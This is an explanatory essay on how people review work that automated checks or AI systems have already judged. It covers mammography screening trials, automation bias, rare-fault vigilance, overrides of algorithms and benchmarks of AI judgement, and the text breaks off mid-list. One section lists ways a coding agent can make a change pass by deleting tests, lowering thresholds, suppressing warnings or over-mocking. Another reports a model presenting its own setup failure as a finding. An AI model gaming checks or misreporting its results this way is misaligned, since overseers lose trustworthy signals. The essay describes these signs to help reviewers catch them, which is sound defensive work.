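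*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.2% of mammograms in the AI group scored 10. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in that group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They also found more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

The number of interval cancers is a better measure of what screening misses. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without,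 a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the first of these results as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That is too strong. The groups had 82 and 93 interval cancers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. An expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) that the reduction was not statistically significant. The trial set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it succeeded.

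The sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation. The AI group had 420 screening and interval cancers combined and the control group had 355, although randomisation should have given them about the same number to find. AI-supported screening probably found many of the extra cancers earlier than they would otherwise have been found, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade growths that most often raise this worry.

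MASAI supports dropping the second reading of mammograms that score below 10. It doesn't show that a programme can safely take the much larger step of leaving low-risk mammograms unread, because at least one radiologist still read every image. It also tested the routing, the visible scores and the highlighting together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. The radiologists also relied heavily on their own judgement. They were told to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled 38.9% of them.

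A Spanish study of 31,301 women comes closer to testing unread images. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes a strategy in which AI alone assesses low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. It reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but the recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer. The researchers applied both this strategy and standard screening to the same women, so two radiologists still read the low-risk mammograms. The results are therefore an estimate of what the AI strategy would find if used alone.

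### Four routing policies

The table uses the opening example to compare the main options. It assumes that a reviewer catches 90% of faults in flagged items and 60% in passed ones, roughly as the radiologists did in the data of Bernstein and colleagues. In the last row, as in MASAI, one reviewer checks every item and a second also checks the flagged ones.

| Policy | Reviews | Items nobody opens | Faulty items that get through |
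|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | None | 32 |
| Flagged items only | 650 | 9,350, of which 40 are faulty | 56 |
| Flagged items plus a random 5% of passed items | About 1,120 | About 8,880, of which 38 are faulty | About 55 |
| Depth scaled to risk | 10,650 | None | 18 to 32, depending on how much the second reviewer adds |

Reviewing everything finds 24 more faulty items than reviewing only the flagged ones, but requires 9,350 more reviews. At $20 per review, each additional faulty item found costs about $7,800, the break-even figure given earlier. Reviewers still miss 32 faulty items when they review everything, and they may miss more if the volume makes them less thorough, as Newman's survey suggests it can.

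The clinical laboratories review only flagged items when their software releases results automatically. This is by far the cheapest of the four policies, and it makes sense where misses are rare and do little harm. However, the organisation learns nothing about its misses until they cause trouble. In the example, the reviewers would find 144 faulty items in the flagged queue but could not tell whether the check had let through 40 more or 400. Most research on the policy also estimates its effects rather than measuring them in practice. Only two of the 11 chest X-ray studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed were prospective, and the share of images that the software removed ranged from 15% to 99.8%.

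Reviewing only the changes that automated checks flag is a poor fit for software development at present, because the checks don't reliably catch misunderstood instructions. A change that passes every check may be about as likely to contain this fault as one that fails, so the reviewer will find it mainly by chance.

Adding a random sample of passed items does little to stop faults getting through. The sample in the table contains about two faulty items, and the reviewer finds one of them. Baudin gives a more extreme example from manufacturing, in which a supplier with a record of three defects per million delivers 1,000 parts. Without inspection, the delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 parts raises this to 99.7%, and reaching 99.9% requires inspecting 760.

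The sample still gives useful information. With such a good supplier, Baudin treats even one defective part as strong evidence that something in the supplier's process has changed, and inspects everything until the problem is solved. A random sample of passed items also lets a team estimate its false omission rate, although for faults as rare as one in 234, a few hundred items give only a rough figure. The sample has to be random because a reviewer who picks suspicious-looking items will get a rate that applies only to those items.

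Course notes from the University of Rhode Island recommend no inspection of incoming parts from a supplier with a stable process that meets set quality requirements, full inspection of critical parts, and sampling in most other cases. The same company can use all three approaches at once. Similarly, a software team could review every change to its payment code, whatever the automated checks report, but only a sample of changes to an internal dashboard.

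Scaling the depth of review to risk gives every item some attention and the riskiest items more. The results depend on how AI and human readings are combined. De Vries and colleagues compared 17 ways of doing this on the same 10,889 women. In one simulated version, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall. This reduced human readings by 37% and missed none of the 106 cancers that routine screening had found. Another version, which used a different threshold, also let the AI replace the second reader when both the AI and the first reader favoured recall. It reduced human readings by 44% and missed one cancer.

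The researchers' preferred version used some of the readings it saved for an extra human review of women whom the AI had flagged but routine reading had cleared. It found 10.4% more cancers than routine screening, with up to 31% fewer readings. However, only the extra review took place in the live service. The savings come from simulations that assume radiologists would read the same way if they knew no second person would look.

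A policy like this misses the faults that only a deeper review would reveal, and the brief look will find very little if it repeats what the checks have already done. For the date picker, a reviewer could take a minute to open the dashboard and try to select two dates in different months. This would expose the misread request, even though the type checker, the linter and the agent's own tests had all passed the change.

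## Reviewing an item the checks have already judged

A reviewer who opens the date-picker change sees that the tests have passed, and perhaps a few AI comments, before reading any code. These verdicts are useful, but people who see one early tend to look where it points and accept what it concludes. A sensible procedure therefore controls when the reviewer sees it:

1. Read what the change is for, in the original request if possible.
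2. Form a view of the item before opening the verdict, where time allows.
3. Compare the two and settle any disagreement by going back to the item.
4. Record the reason for agreeing with the check or overriding it.

The second step has the most evidence behind it, and much of that comes from medicine.

### Reading the purpose first

Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners complain of having to reconstruct the intent behind AI-written code instead of checking the code against it. This is slow, and the reviewer may infer the wrong intent. For example, a filter by calendar month looks reasonable to a reviewer who hasn't read that the user wanted to filter between any two dates.

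In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, some software engineers used the prompt behind a piece of code to guide their review. The engineers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly. If the prompt is missing, the reviewer can ask for it. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* advises asking for a smaller pull request when the description is empty or the reviewer can't state the pull request's purpose in one sentence.

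Knowing the purpose also helps a reviewer decide which file to open first. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier experiment in which 106 people reviewed files in different orders and were more likely to find a bug in a file they inspected early.

These findings don't prove that reading the purpose first leads to better reviews. The main argument for doing so is that a reviewer can notice that a request was misread only if they have read it themselves.

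### How a verdict affects the person who reads it

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias in diagnosis. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

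| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well. Experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly.

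The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers also made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists too, so the fall is likely larger than it would be if measured from unaided reading. The experiment shows that a wrong verdict can mislead even experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

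A reviewer can follow wrong advice from an automated aid or miss a problem that the aid did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Errors of omission matter most for items that passed the checks. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and its test set had unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that readers take the absence of a prompt to mean that nothing is there.

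Training may not solve this. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model available. Those who were shown deliberately wrong advice from the model in three cases reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

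### When reviewers correct the machine

A French study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict this. It used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or a commercial AI system read each case first and marked anything suspicious. The second reader, always a radiologist, then saw the marks and made the final decision. The researchers randomised whether a radiologist or the AI read first, and whether the second reader knew which it was.

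Second readers were more willing to overturn the AI. Among equally accurate first opinions, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI. Second readers corrected an error in 13.6% of cases when they didn't know who had read first, and in 19.1% when they did. Yet final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%).

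Both results can be true because the AI made more errors to begin with. On its own it was right 74.0% of the time, while the radiologists who read first averaged 84.5%. The researchers had set the AI to find about as many cancers as the radiologists did, which led it to raise many more false alarms. The second readers caught a larger share of the AI's errors and narrowed the gap from 10.5 percentage points to 4.2, but more errors still remained than when a radiologist read first.

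Their scepticism also had a cost, because they dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers. They dismissed no correct marks by radiologists.

These radiologists resisted the AI better than those in Dratsch's experiment, possibly because Sossavi and colleagues had told them how accurate it was and how it typically failed. Dratsch's participants, by contrast, began with ten correct suggestions in a row. Another possible reason is that the AI marked particular spots, which a reader could inspect. Some marks were easier to dismiss than others. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about coarse calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, but only 21% of those about masses.

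The study compared AI opinions with human ones and had no condition without a first opinion, so it can't rule out that both kinds influenced the second readers. The second readers found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings in which the first reader, human or AI, had missed it.

### Code reviewers who start from an AI review

The most direct evidence from software is an experiment that Tufano and colleagues ran with 29 developers. The developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines in which the researchers had planted defects. Some started from scratch, some started from a review by ChatGPT, and others started from a review that the researchers had written to cover every planted defect and presented as AI-generated. Each condition had 24 reviews.

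| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted defects reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually all |
| Distinct lines that reviewers commented on, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

The developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT had raised. Its reviews already contained 42% of the planted defects on average, so the developers added few of their own. They reported more issues in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Reading and verifying someone else's comments takes time, and there was no sign that even the complete review saved any. The differences in time were not statistically significant.

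Individual reviews covered about as many lines of code in each condition, but developers who started from an AI review tended to overlap more in where they commented than those who started from scratch. A second human reviewer will therefore probably add less if both reviewers have read the same AI comments first.

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the time, and current AI reviewers would probably find more. The complete review suggests that people would then report more defects by keeping what the AI had found, even if they looked nowhere else. Their narrower attention would matter only for defects that the AI missed, but the four AI reviewers in Zhang's benchmark together still missed more than half of the issues that people had raised.

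Seeing comments early can also help. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 85 participants in which existing review comments helped people find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said that an AI would probably spot a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations, but a person would never find it in three minutes.

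Tufano and colleagues recommend reading the AI review after a manual one, although they didn't test that order. GitHub recommends letting its AI reviewer go first, so that the author can fix the obvious problems before a person reviews the change. These recommendations are compatible if the AI comments go to the author first and the reviewer reads the corrected code before opening any remaining comments.

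### Making an independent view affordable

Hiding the verdict until the reviewer clicks to see it adds very little review time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes two randomised trials at Meta of a tool that turns reviewers' comments into suggested code. When reviewers could see the suggestions, they spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well. When Meta collapsed the suggestions so that reviewers had to open them, the extra time disappeared. The trials didn't measure the quality of review, so they don't show whether hiding the suggestions affects it.

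A stricter approach makes the reviewer commit to an answer before seeing the checks' verdict. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such functions in 2021 with 199 participants, and *Trusting the Tool* cites their work as evidence that these functions reduce over-reliance on AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests versions for code review, such as asking reviewers to name the failure they expect before they see the test results. It also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past the prompt.

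It therefore seems best to save a full independent reading for changes where missing a problem would have serious consequences. For the rest, the reviewer can predict one likely failure. With the date picker, this might be a range that runs from one month into the next. The prediction takes a few seconds and gives the reviewer something specific to look for in the tests.

Running the program is another way to form a view without relying on the checks. Reviewers seem to do more of this with AI-written changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they spend on each. Running or trying out the code ranked about one place higher for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones, and writing feedback ranked nearly one place lower.

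### Staying alert when faults are rare

Reviewers find it hardest to form an independent view of items that passed the checks, because most of those items are fine. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Evans and colleagues found it when they added mammograms with cancer to radiologists' routine work, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in airport security officers and drivers.

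People still seem able to recognise a target when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that searchers mainly change how much evidence they demand before reporting one. A leading theory adds a second threshold, for how long to search before giving up. Eye-movement research described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* shows that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare and decide faster that nothing is there, which supports this theory. Evans and colleagues also found that many of the missed cancers were visible. Radiologists missed 15 of the added cancers in routine work, but all six who took part in the later session found seven of them.

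Attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that were tried, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they increased false alarms. This result is one argument for planting test items among real ones. Feedback on its own can make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets when told after each answer whether it was right. After a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers, they apparently learn to expect nothing.

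These findings come from visual search and may not carry over to code review. The closest evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written pull requests on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

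Yu and colleagues think habituation is a better explanation than justified trust, because reviewers with good reason to trust the code would still have inspected it just as closely. Their argument isn't very convincing, because if the agents' code improved, reviewers would find less to comment on however closely they looked, and the study didn't measure the code's quality.

Reviewers also comment less on changes that show no sign of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests that used AI and to 46% on the others. Trust in agents can't explain the second decline, so a heavier workload may be part of the reason for both.

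Reviewers can decide what to inspect before starting, so that a feeling that the change is probably fine doesn't end the review early. GitHub suggests picking the most important change in logic and following it from input to output, including empty and extreme values and the permission checks on each branch. Its guide gives this three minutes of a ten-minute review.

### Signs that an agent shaped the work to satisfy a check

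A pass means little if the change has weakened the check that produced it. An agent can make a failing test pass by correcting the code, or get rid of the failure by deleting the test. GitHub therefore advises reviewers to look at build scripts, test settings and coverage limits before reading any application code. Any weakening should block the change until the author has justified it. The table lists warning signs, with examples of acceptable reasons.

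| Sign | How it can produce a pass | What might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A deleted, renamed or skipped test | The test that would fail no longer runs | The request was to remove the feature |
| A lower coverage requirement or a higher complexity limit | The same code now meets the limit | Splitting the function would make it harder to follow |
| A suppressed warning | The linter ignores the problem | A stated reason that fits that line of code |
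| A build step that now runs only under certain conditions | The step never examines this change | The step is irrelevant to this kind of change |
| A test command that always reports success | Failures no longer stop the change | Very little |
| Many mocks, which are stand-ins for real components | The tests exercise the stand-ins | The real component is slow or belongs to another company |

Böckeler began her reviews with suppressed warnings and raised thresholds. Her experience shows why it is worth asking about them before assuming the worst. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, she reports that her agent often raised the limit on how many branches a function may have. When she pressed it, it suggested good ways to simplify the code. She later found that this was the only rule she had written no guidance for, so the agent had no instruction to raise the limit only as a last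 resort.

People often use mocks in tests too, but *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents add them more often, at 36% compared with 28%. Deleting tests may be less typical of agents than the warnings suggest. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Changes involving agents had 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting tests, depending on the type of change, than human-written changes of similar size in the same project. They also modified existing tests less often and added new ones more often. The study covers only merged changes, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst cases.

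The low rate of modification could itself be a warning sign. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed even though they no longer checked the updated behaviour. Since nothing fails, the agent gets no signal to act on. A reviewer who reads only the changed files will miss the problem too, because the outdated test isn't among them.

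For any substantial change in logic, GitHub recommends requiring a new test that fails on the old code. The reviewer should base the test on the request, since a test based on the agent's code may repeat the agent's misunderstanding. For the date picker, the test could select 28 January to 3 February. It would fail on both the old version and the agent's filter by calendar month, which would show that the agent misread the request.

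### Recording the reason

Sánchez cites Sokol, who recommends in an opinion article on medical ethics that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. The reason can't just be that the system produced it. Sokol's concern is partly legal, because patients in England have begun to bring negligence claims that name AI as a possible factor. This is professional advice, and it doesn't establish that writing down a reason improves the decision.

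A record is most useful if it names the evidence. "Tests pass, looks good" only repeats the verdict. If the record is "Tests pass, but they all pick two dates in the same month, and the request was for any two dates", the author can see what to fix and a colleague can see which test is missing. An approval can be just as brief, for example "Selected 28 January to 3 February in the running dashboard and got the right data".

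## Making judgment calls that cannot be written as rules

A reviewer can settle the date-picker change by reading the request, but some decisions aren't answered by any request, test or style guide. These judgment calls are a large part of the design and intent work that Newman and colleagues' respondents reported doing more of. When the rules don't settle a case, it helps to know why. A reviewer who lacks a fact should find it, but no fact will resolve a disagreement about what matters most.

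### Five reasons a rule may not settle a decision

Sometimes an automated check lacks a fact needed to judge the code. In one of the experiments in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler had a model assess the structure of her dashboard from data on how many imports and calls connected each file to the others. One of the biggest problems it reported was a factory, a component that creates and connects the other parts of a program. She had added it on purpose, and a factory naturally has many connections. The model also flagged a data definition shared by the front end and the back end, although sharing one is a common way to keep the two consistent.

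A later AI review that read the code recognised that both had a purpose, so some of the missing context was in the code, which the first analysis hadn't examined. Other facts are never recorded in the code. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* mentions a team's decision to tolerate some untidy code for business reasons, and the knowledge of which conventions the system depends on and which are just habit.

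Sometimes nobody has stated the purpose of a request, such as one for an export button on the dashboard. A manager who wants figures for a presentation needs a short, rounded table, while one who plans further analysis needs every row. An agent could build either version, write tests for it and pass them. The reviewer can't work out which version is right by reading the code more carefully, so they have to ask.

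Two rules can also conflict. When Böckeler limited the length of files and functions, the agent split code into smaller pieces, which was often an improvement. But in the dashboard's browser code, the smaller components had to pass more and more values along a growing chain. If a team also limits how many values a component may receive, the agent may be unable to satisfy one limit without breaking the other. The team could write a rule for which limit takes priority, but 50 rules make 1,225 possible pairs, and writing a tie-breaker for a conflict that may never occur is rarely worth the effort.

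The words of a rule may not settle whether it applies to a case. The best-known example, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He argued that judges deciding doubtful cases have to make a choice that the words don't dictate.

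The aim of a rule may not settle how it applies, as Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The people who banned vehicles from a park wanted peace and quiet there. Until someone turned up with an electric toy car, they had not had to decide how much quiet they would give up for children's enjoyment.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart in 1958 that even the core of a rule's meaning depends on the rule's purpose. He imagined a group that wants to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it's far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. If Fuller is right, a check can apply a rule's words correctly and still flag something the rule was never meant to stop.

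Böckeler gives one of her AI reviewers a rule much like Hart's, that the dashboard must never send user names to the browser. A full name is in the rule's core, but a person's initials or nickname would be in its penumbra.

Competent people may also disagree about what is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals and then discuss their disagreements in pairs. From the transcripts, Baig and colleagues attributed 21% of the disagreements to differences in values. For example, one researcher might care more about a proposal's novelty and the other about its feasibility.

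Another 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Many disagreements that look like differences of taste are therefore partly about facts, and two reviewers should check for factual differences before concluding that they want different things.

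### Meehl's broken leg

When a check does give a verdict, a reviewer can be justified in overriding it because of a fact the check didn't consider. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no term for broken legs, so a sensible person ignores its prediction.

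The override is right because the fact is easy to verify and almost always keeps people at home. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. Suppose a check gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right 80% of the time. A reviewer who overrides 100 of its verdicts at random corrects about 20 errors and turns about 80 correct verdicts into wrong ones. To improve accuracy, the reviewer has to pick out cases where the check is more likely to be wrong than right.

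If a check is right 80% of the time, a fact justifies overriding it only if that fact is more than four times as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones. If the check is right 95% of the time, the fact must be more than 19 times as common. A broken leg easily passes this test, but a vague feeling that a case is unusual probably doesn't. These figures apply when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is much worse, weaker evidence can justify overriding a pass.

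Meehl didn't think that exceptions like the broken leg were common. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong changes than right ones. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Clinicians did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

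### Overrides in hiring, bail and other work

Field studies can show whether people who override software have information that it lacks. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. After the companies adopted the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer.

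The economists counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants were similar. If the managers had mostly been acting on useful private knowledge, their hires should have stayed longer. The result is an average, so some individual exceptions were probably good decisions, and length of stay is only part of what makes a good employee.

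In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied individual judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody learns how a detained person would have behaved if released. To get around this, the economists used the fact that cases were assigned almost randomly to judges, some of whom released more people than others.

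"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Some evidence suggests that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events.

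Human discretion helps more when the software has bad or little information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff, who also had the caller's account and the family's records, were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides of a stocking tool reduced profit overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing, which have the least sales history for the tool to learn from.

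These findings support Meehl's view that overrides can be valuable but that most people make too many. None of the evidence comes from software development, where teams often don't find out whether rejecting a change was the right decision. The studies also measure decisions mainly by one outcome, such as length of stay or misconduct before trial. A judge who detains someone because a possible new crime would be very serious may be weighing harms differently from the algorithm, so a lower accuracy score doesn't prove the judge made a mistake.

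That objection is even stronger when the purpose is unknown or people disagree about values, because a formula then has no correct verdict to predict. A reviewer deciding whether the dashboard should show initials learns very little from evidence that formulas usually beat people at forecasting.

### How well AI models make these calls

Formulas like those Meehl discussed use a fixed set of inputs, but an AI model can read a whole proposal and give an opinion on it. TASTE measures how often such opinions match those of experienced researchers. Baig and colleagues used a model to write 135 proposals and had ten researchers score them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal. They selected 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. A model gets a pair right if it prefers the same proposal as that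 researcher.

Guessing would score 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% with its maximum reasoning effort and 48% with low effort, and every other model was within the range expected from chance. Scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the best model and the researchers is probably real. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were at the frontier on general benchmarks for AI agents.

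Some of the errors arose because the models focused on how well each proposal answered its research question, even though they saw the same scoring guide that told researchers not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs.

The models were also sensitive to details that should be irrelevant. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* also reports that small changes to the set-up produced very different verdicts on novelty. If a team uses a model for this kind of judgement, it should at least run each comparison in both orders and discard the result if the answer changes.

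The researchers' 77% applies to pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model that judged proposals better than the researchers did could still score badly.

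*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the literature available up to 2025 and compared their proposals with papers published in the same fields in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. This makes a reviewer's job harder, because the chance of success is harder to see than good presentation.

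Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own work. An October round included six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgement.

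In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. To catch the mistake, someone had to ask whether the result made sense given how the experiment worked, because checking the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to let a model judge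 whether its own work is good enough.

### The boundary moves

Any list of decisions that only people can make is likely to become outdated. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Fable's average was 17 points higher in the next round a few weeks later, which is a large improvement if the two rounds are comparable.

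AI models already do well at some kinds of judgement, especially when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model did better than human experts at designing experiments for a fixed problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

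A clear measure of success helps even more. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception. Public benchmarks determined whether a method worked. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. Once people agree on how to measure success, a method can be chosen largely by trying many and keeping the best, and agents can try far more than a person can.

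Teams can also extend what automated checks cover by giving a model a small judgment to make and limiting what it can do. One of Böckeler's linter rules warns about code that uses the type "any", which switches off type checking for a value. A strict version of the rule would require a specific type every time, although some types only clutter the code. She rewrote the warning message to explain both concerns and ask the agent to decide whether to add a specific type. If the agent decides against it, it must suppress the warning on that line and give its reason there.

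When the agent raises a numerical limit instead, the rule stays on, and the warning returns if the code grows past the new limit. In both cases the agent has some discretion, and a reviewer can see each time the agent uses it.

This approach works because the agent can find most of the relevant facts in the code and a bad decision is easy to reverse. It works less well for the export button, because the agent can't tell from the code why someone wanted it. An agent could still recognise that it needs to ask. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome and waits for a person on consequential decisions. A team should test this claim on a few ambiguous requests before relying on it.

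Disagreements about values are harder to delegate to a model. It can list the considerations on each side and predict what a particular group would prefer, but a person still has to choose the group and take responsibility for the decision.

### Making a call that others can check

Suppose an agent adds a list of the most active members to the dashboard and shows their initials. The automated review passes the change because it contains no names. The reviewer has to decide whether initials are acceptable, and can do so in four steps.

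1. Name the missing rule. "We ban user names in the browser, and we have never decided whether initials count" is more useful than "this feels wrong". If the reviewer can't name a gap, an existing rule may already settle the case.

2. State the deciding fact, meaning the one that would reverse the decision if it were different. Here it could be that most of the chat spaces have fewer than ten members, so that anyone who uses them can tell who "B.K." is. In a space with 5,000 members, initials would identify far fewer people. This step also guards against weak overrides, because a reviewer who can't find such a fact probably hasn't found a broken leg.

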